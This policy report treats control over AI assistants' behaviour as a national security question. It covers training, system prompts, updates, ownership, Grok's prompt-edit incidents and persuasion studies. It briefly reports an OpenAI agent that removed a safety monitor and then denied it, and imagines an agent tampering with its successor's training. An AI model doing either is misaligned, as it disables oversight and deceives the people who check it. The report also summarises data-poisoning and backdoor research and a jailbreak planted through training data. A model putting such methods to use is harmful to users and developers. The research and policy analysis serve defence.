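# Who controls the objectives of a widely used AI assistant, as a national security question

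## What steers an AI assistant, and how a security review weighs it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is a program that answers questions, writes text and code and, increasingly, carries out tasks such as searching the web or editing files. Each runs on a large language model, a network of billions of numbers ("weights") that produces text one fragment at a time. The model's behaviour comes from training, not from rules that a programmer writes. A company serves the same few models to all its users, so one change can reach hundreds of millions of people at once. Governments have therefore begun to ask who can make such a change, much as they ask who owns a port or a telephone network.

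Advocates of a security approach, including Banerjee and Aarne (2026) in *AI Integrity*, argue that hostile states have growing reasons to tamper with these systems and that market incentives alone will not lead companies to pay for the defence. Sceptics reply that calling an issue a security matter closes debates that should stay open. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes the claim that the United States must not regulate AI because China might then win, argues that security framing turns choices with several legitimate answers into questions of national survival.

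### Control points

A control point is any place where someone can change an assistant's behaviour. The six most important follow the order in which a company builds and runs its product.

Developers start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. Whoever chooses the collection shapes the model, as does, to a lesser degree, anyone who can publish text that the developer later gathers. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Applying this result to the leading models means extrapolating, because they are far larger. But an outsider has already managed something similar. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny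 the Liberator put text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for training, and users could then get past the safety guardrails of its R1 model.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the developer and blogger Willison quotes OpenAI's outline of the process, in which staff first fine-tune the pretrained model on ideal answers written by people. Then, in reinforcement learning, each answer the model tries receives a score, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. To decide which answers deserve a good score, a company may keep a written specification of how the model should behave.

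The remaining control points lie outside the weights. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation, usually unseen by the user. Changing it requires only a text edit, with no training, which is how unauthorised edits altered the answers of xAI's assistant Grok in 2025. Search and tool software determines which web pages, stored memories and files reach the model, and which actions it can take. An engineer could drop a news source from the search results and bias the model's answers without changing the model itself.

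The update release comes last and puts a new model, prompt or piece of code in front of users. The people, software and approvals it passes through make up the update pipeline, which can move quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Willison notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had by then gone through five major updates since its launch.

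The times in this table are typical orders of magnitude, and companies differ.

| Control point | Speed of a change | Who normally makes it | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Months; it takes effect with the next large training run | Data and training teams; outsiders whose published text the developer gathers | Data records, if the company keeps them; very little in the finished weights |
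| Reward and fine-tuning | Days to weeks | Post-training teams; contractors who write or rate answers; users, through feedback buttons | Training logs and new weights; outsiders see only different behaviour |
| Written specification | Hours to edit, weeks or months for training to catch up | Research, policy and legal staff together | A dated public version, if the company publishes it |
| System prompt | Minutes | The operator's engineers; business customers, for their own applications | An entry in the version history; usually nothing the user can see |
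| Search and tool software | Hours to days | Product engineers; outside suppliers of search results | Code history and server logs; the weights stay the same |
| Update release | Hours to days | Release engineers and the executives who approve | Deployment logs; sometimes a public notice |

Pretraining data and the system prompt, at the two ends of the table, are hard to investigate for opposite reasons. A poisoned document leaves almost no trace in the model, although pretraining data is slow to change. A system prompt leaves a plain record inside the company, but someone can alter it minutes after an inspection.

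### Two senses of "objective function"

Engineers use "objective function" strictly, for the quantity that training makes a model maximise or minimise. For reinforcement learning its simplest form is:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\, r(x, y) \,]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. $D$ is the collection of training prompts and $x$ is one prompt from it. $\pi_\theta$ is the model, which gives every possible answer to $x$ some probability, and $y$ is one answer drawn according to those probabilities. $r(x, y)$ is the reward, a single number for how good that answer is. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and answers, and $J(\theta)$ is that average. Training looks for weights that make it as large as possible. (Developers usually also subtract a penalty that stops the model from drifting too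 far from its earlier version.)

At this stage, the developer's aims affect the model only through $r$, and small changes to $r$ can have large effects. The flattering version of GPT-4o is an example. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes weakened the primary signal, which had held flattery in check.

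In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The frank answer wins on the primary signal alone, but when the two signals are averaged equally, it gets 0.6 and the flattering answer gets 0.7. Training now pushes towards flattery, though nobody has written an instruction to flatter. A malicious insider could make the same adjustment on purpose, and it would look like ordinary tuning in the logs.

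Pretraining has its own objective, which is to minimise the error in predicting text. The objective function is the same whatever the text, so a person who swaps the training data changes the model without changing the function.

In policy debate, people use "objective function" loosely for everything that determines what an assistant aims at, including its specification, system prompt and tools. An official whose legal demand used the term in the strict sense might receive a line of mathematics and a scoring program, and learn nothing about a system prompt that the operator can rewrite long after training has ended. In a security review, control over an assistant's objectives means control over all six points.

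### A written objective: OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness, the foundation, means that the model should grasp what people want and not merely follow their words, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the reason that models now take more consequential actions and meet situations their instructions do not address.

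The Spec also divides authority among OpenAI, developers and users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them; developers direct their own applications within those boundaries; and users direct the work within the limits set by both. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority, an arrangement OpenAI calls the chain of command. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with its predecessor and found the chain fundamentally unchanged. The Spec is still the only source of "root-level" instructions, which neither developers nor users can override.

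Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI had moved a rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root level to user level, where a user can override it. He could compare the two versions because both are public, but nobody outside the company can do the same for a reward signal.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and gives four reasons why the company's models do not fully follow it. Training may lag behind the text, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can accidentally teach conflicting behaviour. It can never cover every situation that arises in real use. Finally, a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then act differently in a new situation.

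The Spec is not the $r$ in the formula above. Staff have to turn its sentences into example answers, ratings and scoring rules, and some of its meaning can be lost in the process. More can be lost in training, because what the model learns to do to get a high score may not be what the Spec describes. In October 2026 OpenAI again conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

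A reviewer therefore cannot treat an unobjectionable Spec as proof of an unobjectionable model, or a departure from the Spec as proof of tampering. The Spec does help people tell a bug from a feature, as OpenAI puts it, and the company has published test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible. However, the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes memory, monitoring and other layers. It does address one control point outside the weights, because OpenAI promises in it never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. A reader of the Spec cannot check whether the company keeps this promise.

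### How an assistant differs from a recommendation feed

Much of the political experience with foreign control of software comes from recommendation feeds, especially TikTok's, which rank content made by other people. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), TikTok's algorithm picks videos for each user based on their earlier interactions, and the company also promotes or demotes some content for business and other goals. An AI assistant differs from a feed in that it generates the content itself and can also take actions.

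An investigator can't measure steering in an assistant the way they can in a video feed. The videos on a feed exist independently of the ranking, so a researcher can compare how many people upload clips on a subject with how often the feed shows those clips. An assistant writes a new answer for each user, so there is no stock of unshown answers to compare it with. The investigator has to generate test conversations and decide what a fair answer would have looked like. Users may also find it harder to tell where a claim comes from, because an assistant's answer often blends many sources into one voice, while a video comes with an account name.

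An AI assistant that can act can cause a kind of harm that a feed cannot cause by ranking. Someone who controls a coding assistant could have it insert security flaws into software without changing anybody's mind. But an assistant that searches the web also ranks sources, and one that remembers past conversations adapts to its user much as a feed does.

### Three meanings of "strategic asset"

Officials often call something a strategic asset without defining the term. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) proposes a rough formula in which an asset's strategic level is its importance times its externality times its "nationalization". Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others, so firms or individual military bodies acting alone will not give the asset the attention it deserves. Nationalization here means the degree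 to which one country's gain from that externality is a rival's loss. Because the three factors are multiplied, an asset can be vital and still score low. The paper gives nuclear weapons as a possible example, since states may already take full account of their effects.

A widely used assistant plausibly scores on all three. Many people and offices depend on it, and its maker would bear only part of the harm if it misled a country or stopped working there. A rival government could benefit from either. A government can use the formula to decide when to pay attention, but not to decide what it should want. The debate over assistants involves three different aims.

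- **Keep it out of hostile hands.** No adversary should be able to alter the assistant. Security engineers call this property integrity.
- **Keep it available.** The country should not lose a service it relies on. Ding and Dafoe's parallel is nitrate in the First World War, when a British blockade cut Germany off from the Chilean supplies it needed for explosives.
- **Use it as an instrument.** The state exploits its own hold over the assistant, by granting or refusing access or by steering what the assistant tells people.

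One episode involved all three. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). The ostensible motive was to keep dangerous hacking ability out of the wrong hands. For businesses and government users in allied countries, it was a loss of supply without warning or contractual remedy. It also showed that a state can use control over access as an instrument. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to such models is now a privilege the producing state can withdraw within days.

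The episode also weakens Banerjee and Aarne's claim in *AI Integrity* that availability is well protected because outages cost companies money. The claim holds for breakdowns but not for government orders, which a company must obey even if it loses revenue.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The United States already has a method for judging whether foreign control is dangerous. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of nine senior officials led by the Secretary of the Treasury, uses it to review foreign takeovers and some smaller investments. The method is useful whether or not the committee has legal power over a particular assistant.

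*Risk-based analysis* (2020), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires credible evidence of the risk and an assessment of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is a foreign person's intent and capability to impair national security. Vulnerability is how far the nature of the American business exposes national security to that harm. Consequence is the effect on national security that could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited the vulnerability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), the Director of National Intelligence supplies a threat analysis, and the Treasury and a partner agency normally have 45 days for the first review.

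Suppose a foreign investor wants to buy an American company whose assistant writes code for several federal agencies. The investor's home government can legally compel the investor to help its intelligence services, which have tampered with American software before. This suggests both capability and intent, so the threat is high. After the sale, the investor would appoint the people who approve updates, and the agencies install each update automatically, so the vulnerability is also high. A doctored update could put security flaws into government systems, so the consequence would be severe. Together, these three factors make the risk serious.

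Weakening any one of the three elements can remove most of the risk. If the agencies run their own frozen copy of the model and test every update before installing it, the investor is still hostile but has much less opportunity to tamper with the model. If updates stay automatic but the buyer has neither hostile intent nor a government that could compel it, the vulnerability remains but nobody is likely to exploit it. If the assistant only suggests recipes, a hostile owner with full control could do little damage to national security. The regulation sets no scores or formula, but the elements combine more like numbers multiplied together than numbers added up. Vulnerability is usually the element an American agency can reduce by imposing conditions on a company, since the agency cannot change another state's intentions. CFIUS requires that such conditions be reasonably likely to work and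 that officials be able to verify and monitor compliance.

Applied to assistants, the method has two gaps. It defines the threat as coming from a foreign person, so it never considers a domestic owner or the government itself. It also does not explicitly cover influence on public opinion. In a risk matrix that CFIUS published in July 2026, staff list eight common categories of risk. Two of them, "product integrity" (which covers tampering) and "supply assurance" (which covers withdrawal), match the first two aims above, but both concern products "needed for critical national security missions". An assistant that nudges millions of ordinary users towards a foreign government's view fits neither description, and none of the other six categories mentions influence on opinion. The list is illustrative, so an official could still bring such a case, but would have to establish the consequence from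 evidence about how far assistants can persuade people.

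## Finding out who can change an assistant

A foreign investment review starts from a transaction, so the reviewer usually knows who the owner is from the start. Knowing the owner is of little help with an AI assistant, because vulnerability depends on who can reach the control points, and many of those people own no significant part of the company. A reviewer needs to answer five questions, each of which requires different records.

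| Question | Records to ask for | What the records may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the company? | Share register, charter, prospectus, investor agreements | Vetoes and information rights in side letters |
| Who can legally compel it? | Laws of every country where the company, its parent or its key staff sit; orders the company may disclose | Secret orders; pressure without any order |
| Which staff can release a change? | Access lists for prompts, weights and release tools; approval logs | Emergency bypasses; executives who can overrule the process |
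| Who hosts the system? | Cloud contracts, server locations, administrator accounts | A host's practical power to cut off service or alter the prompt |
| Who supplies the model? | Licence, exact version, digital fingerprint of the weights | Behaviour the model picked up before the company bought it |

Organizations in five countries can have some control over one assistant. For example, a Canadian fund might own a Spanish travel company whose assistant runs on an American cloud service, uses a model from a Chinese laboratory, and takes its system prompt from a contractor in India. A reviewer who checked only the share register would find the Canadian fund but none of the three suppliers.

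A company's answer about which staff can change the assistant deserves the most suspicion, because it will normally be a policy document. A better test is to trace one recent change from the first edit to its release to users, asking at each step who could have skipped that step.

### Owning shares and having working control

Working control is the practical ability to change what an assistant does for its users. It can differ from share ownership in several ways, one of which is that some shares may carry more votes than others. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founders hold 10, with ten votes each, and outside investors hold 90, with one vote each. The founders then have 100 of the 190 votes, or 53 per cent, with a tenth of the shares. A foreign fund that holds 5 of the investors' shares has 2.6 per cent of the votes.

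Even shareholders with a majority of votes can change an assistant only slowly, because they elect directors, who appoint executives, who hire the people who write the reward and the prompt. An engineer with release access can bypass this process and change the product in minutes, although the owners can dismiss that engineer the next day.

A government can force changes to an assistant without owning shares in the company that makes it, as the US export order to Anthropic showed in June 2026. According to a notice written for Anthropic's assistant Claude and reproduced by Willison (2026), the company released the two affected models on 9 June, suspended them on 12 June and restored them on 1 July, the day after the Commerce Department lifted the controls. China's legal power over ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, raised the same issue for the United States.

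Suppliers and lenders can also influence an assistant's developer. A company that cannot train its next model without a supplier's machines may find that supplier harder to refuse than any shareholder. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and several of its suppliers bought shares alongside the public (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Broadcom provides the company with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of its stock on 20 November. Google invested about $10 billion and is still offering another $10 billion, subject to conditions. A reviewer should read those conditions as closely as the share register.

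### Foreign state funds in American laboratories

State-linked investors from at least three countries have bought into Anthropic. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund is one of the largest investors and intends to keep its holding after the IPO, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). Qatar's sovereign wealth fund increased its stake during a $65 billion funding round before the IPO, as Zawya reported in *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund, was among those that gained most from the IPO, according to Fitzgerald's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026).

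*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) puts MGX's gain at $20 billion. Anthropic was valued at just under $1.8 trillion on its first day of trading, so a gain of that size suggests a holding of at least about 1 per cent. A shareholder with 1 per cent and no special rights cannot direct how a laboratory trains its models.

It is still unclear whether any of the three funds has special rights. A fund might hold ordinary or non-voting shares, and it might also have a board seat, a board observer, a veto over certain decisions, or access to non-public technical information. The size of a fund's gain or a promise to stay invested is not evidence either way. The reviewer has to check the charter, the prospectus and each fund's agreement with the company, including their dates. Early investors in American start-ups usually lose their special vetoes when their shares convert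 at a listing, so an agreement signed before the listing may no longer apply.

MGX has also backed rival AI developers and data centres that supply computing power. A review could therefore find that the same investor owns part of an assistant's developer and backs the company that hosts the assistant. Influence over the host's computers might matter more than a 1 per cent shareholding in the developer. These investments do not establish hostile intent, which CFIUS would assess separately, as threat.

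### Grok in 2025

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. Its behaviour went wrong in three well-documented incidents in 2025. Grok had the same owner each time, but the incidents came about in different ways.

In February, users of X noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, which anyone could view, instructing it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, as saying that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin concluded that the system was working as it should. He was only partly right, because the public prompt exposed the edit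 only after one employee, acting alone, had released it to the public.

Removing the line may not have restored the old answers. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that xAI might also be steering Grok through fine-tuning or by adjusting the probabilities of its outputs. When someone called for openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point". The tests are not conclusive evidence of such steering, because a new model version or different search results could also have softened the answers.

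At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give a particular response on a political topic. People who asked about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of a streaming service got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is little evidence. Aric Toler, a reporter at the *New York Times*, documented the pattern that day, and CNBC reproduced it.

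xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed, conceded that whoever made the edit had circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It did not name the person or explain how the edit had got past review. Nor did it disclose what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out. These gaps matter to a security reviewer. A spy with a stolen password, an angry junior engineer and an executive who waved the edit through would all fit the same public statement, and each calls for a different remedy.

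Grok's answers could not establish who had changed it, because a language model has no information about who edited its prompt. Its reply to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim, while replies to other users said that its creators had instructed it to treat the claim as real. Later output blamed a rogue employee.

In July the fault lay in software around the bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated an "upstream code path", meaning software that runs before the bot replies. The update reactivated obsolete instructions, and Grok began to praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler" publicly on X. xAI noticed the responses on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot after the update had been active for 16 hours.

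To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see whether the behaviour stops. They traced the fault to three instructions, including one to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, which made it echo any hatred already in the thread. The company then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

xAI had promised in May to publish its system prompts, but this gave the public no warning. Willison searched the public history of those prompts for one of the three lines, an instruction not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, and did not find it (*Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). xAI was updating that history by hand, and the obsolete text had entered through code. Even so, xAI was more open than most developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System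 Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight of them and found that, by November 2025, only xAI and Anthropic published the prompts of their leading systems.

Two other episodes from that July involved no breach or bug. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that, shortly before the fault, xAI itself had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and that users complained of a tilt to the right. The change was made at the same control point as in February and May and had the same general kind of political effect, but this time the company had approved it, so an inspector looking only for unauthorised edits would miss it.

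The other episode involved no edit. xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Willison (2025) reprinted the company's explanation and the line it added to the prompt, which instructs Grok to rely on independent analysis. If xAI's explanation is right, the owner's opinions were shaping answers without anyone arranging it. A list of people who can change an assistant would not have revealed this, so the reviewer also has to examine the assistant's answers.

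### Outsiders who reach the model through its data

Everyone discussed so far had some connection with the company or legal power over it. People with neither can still change the assistant through its training data.

Banerjee and Aarne describe four types of attacker in their threat model. Nation-states are the most likely, in their view, because they have money, hacking tools and the means to recruit employees, though fear of exposure and retaliation holds them back. Insiders are another type. Junior engineers handle data and weights every day, while executives can often override security controls and justify unusual access as a business need. Terrorist groups might also try, but their skills mostly limit them to crude poisoning of public data. The fourth type is an AI agent with goals its developers did not intend, which might tamper with the training of its own successor. The OpenAI agent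 that removed a safety monitor makes that danger look less remote. Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary criminals, who can earn more from theft and ransom.

They rank poisoned training data as the main route for these attackers. Poisoning the pretraining data requires no inside access, but the attacker cannot tell whether the text will survive the developer's filters. Poisoning post-training data usually requires an insider, although outsiders can manipulate it through the feedback buttons. The three Grok incidents involved a different weakness. All of them came through prompts and surrounding code, and xAI says the July one was an accident. A review that looked only for attackers and poisoned training data would have missed all three.

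Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much text an outsider would need to poison a model. This is the 250-document experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random word fragments, so that the trigger would make the finished model write gibberish. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest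 models, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

Policy discussion tends to omit the limits of this result. Gibberish is easy to teach a model and of modest use to a foreign power. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, cautioned that the pattern might not hold for more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not put the poisoned models through realistic post-training, and in a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to poison varies with model size and with how far training has progressed. The figure of 250 is best read as evidence that a small number of poisoned documents can be enough.

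An attacker also has to get the documents into the collection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted in the comment sections of web pages. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of pages in a large public crawl. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the step that extracts plain text from a page, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting documents passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance for a random page:

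$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

If attempts succeed on 0.13 per cent of pages, placing 250 documents would mean trying about 190,000 pages, which automated commenting could do. This estimate is based on one openly published set of filters, and the leading laboratories may use stricter ones.

Later training may remove much of the effect of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, in text that made up 0.1 per cent of the training data. In their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the rate at which the model favoured the planted brand by 19 percentage points. After ordinary instruction training on clean data, only 2.6 points of that increase remained. Their smallest model kept 7.4 points out of 18.6, so the preference seemed easier to remove from larger models.

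The trend was the opposite for hidden triggers. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93 per cent of test prompts, compared with 13 per cent for the smallest. Without the trigger, the agents behaved normally, and standard capability tests did not reveal the tampering. The poisoned data contained about 240 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, though far smaller amounts still had weaker effects.

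These experiments suggest that poisoning by outsiders works better for planting a narrow hidden behaviour than for shifting an assistant's opinions in general. But the experiments differed in the behaviours they tested and the training they used, and their models were much smaller than commercial ones, so the contrast could shrink or disappear in full-scale models.

A government can also shape training data openly. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of 118 million state media articles, measured the share of state media in the web text that developers collect. The share is substantial in several languages with little text online, and reaches 17.8 per cent for Uyghur. Publishing news is legal, and developers collect it voluntarily, so a reviewer looking for an intruder would find none, even though a model that learned Uyghur from this text would have learned much of it from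 governments.

### Open weights

The maker of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so others can run and alter their own copies. This changes the answers to several of the reviewer's questions. If an American hospital group downloads a model from a Chinese laboratory and runs it on its own servers, the laboratory cannot edit the system prompt, choose the search results, push an update or switch the service off. A Chinese official who later compelled the laboratory to change the model would affect the laboratory's own app and its next release, but not the hospital group's copy.

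Those powers pass to whoever runs the copy. The Chinese developer Zhipu makes its model weights public. The Future of Life Institute noted that the user or hosting service decides the system prompt for these models, and that Zhipu does not disclose the one it uses on its own service. The same model can therefore behave differently in the maker's app, at a cloud provider and in the hospital, and a finding about one version may not apply to the others. If the hospital rents the model from a cloud provider, that provider and its staff can also change it.

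The hospital's copy keeps whatever the laboratory trained into the weights, including slants, refusals and any hidden trigger, and these operate without further access by the laboratory. Every downloaded copy of R1 would contain the backdoor that Pliny the Liberator planted through DeepSeek's training data. Further training by the new host can change behaviour, but Hu and colleagues' agents kept their planted behaviour through a full course of clean post-training. A host therefore cannot assume that its own fine-tuning has removed a problem it doesn't know about.

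Hosting a copy at least gives the hospital a fixed model to review. The hospital can record a digital fingerprint of the weights, have specialists search them for hidden objectives, and confirm a year later that it is running the same file. With a remote service, the maker could replace the model the day after the inspection. But hosted copies don't receive corrections automatically. If the maker finds a dangerous flaw and publishes a corrected version, the old copies stay in service until each host replaces them.

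## Estimating how far a controller could shift public opinion

Few people run a fixed copy of a model, so a hostile controller could slant the answers that most users receive. The effect on public opinion would depend on how many people changed their minds, by how much and for how long. Researchers have measured AI persuasion many times, but usually by having a chatbot argue openly with paid participants. A controller who wanted to avoid detection would more likely leave the assistant looking ordinary and slant its answers only on subjects that served the controller's aims.

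### Eight weeks with a covertly slanted chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something close to this by randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups. The covert group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade. A comparison group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

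Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, so it can be used to compare effects measured on different scales. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert effect is equivalent to 1 percentage point and the open effect to 21.

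The 1-point estimate is uncertain. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and by a rough calculation the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 0.09 standard deviations. The true covert effect could therefore be zero or as high as 0.12, though the range narrows if the analysis takes account of each person's earlier answers. Even 0.12 is only a third of the effect of the open conversation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that covert persuasion was much weaker than open persuasion, but it measures the size of the covert effect imprecisely.

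The average also mixes people who discussed the policy often with people who never raised it. If only a tenth of users raised it, an average shift of 1 point would mean a shift of 10 points among those who did. The covert arguments would then have worked rather well on the few people who encountered them, and a controller could do far better by choosing a subject that people ask about every week, such as a war in the news. If nearly everyone raised the policy, the arguments were weak and changing the subject would not help.

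Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments which place people in debates with chatbots probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force their users to debate.

### What open persuasion achieves

Those experiments report large effects. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares leading AI models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not learn whether their partner was a person or a machine. A control group discussed a non-political topic.

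The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI models beat them by a further 4.6 points. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by 21.

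Most of the model's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. A model limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

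When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A follow-up on donations, about four and a half months later, found no remaining effect from either.

An earlier, larger study bears more directly on the control points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports that the responses came from more than 42,000 people in Britain and puts the average shift in opinion at around 10 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

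Changes to training after pretraining raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changes to the chatbot's written instructions by up to 27 per cent. The more successful training method used a second model, which the researchers trained on past conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Telling the chatbot to supply facts and evidence was the most effective written instruction. Giving it personal information about the user added less than half a point on average.

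These methods correspond to the reward and the system prompt. A controller doesn't need a bigger model or personal data on every citizen. A more persuasive version might not look suspicious, because an ordinary product update can evidently change persuasiveness as much as a deliberate effort can. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 releases of GPT-4o, which they treated as equal in scale and different only in their later training, and found the newer one 3.5 points more persuasive. A drop in accuracy might be a warning sign, since accuracy fell wherever the researchers' methods made models more persuasive.

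### Candidates and political action

A hostile state might want to change people's preferences between candidates as well as their policy opinions. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in 2024 and 2025, Lin and colleagues had voters talk to chatbots that favoured one of the leading candidates. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that, in the American experiment with more than 2,000 people, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. This was about four times the average effect of the political advertisements that researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* notes that the team contacted participants again weeks later, and AEI calls the changes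 durable.

The advantage over advertising holds across several companies' models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four American developers on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

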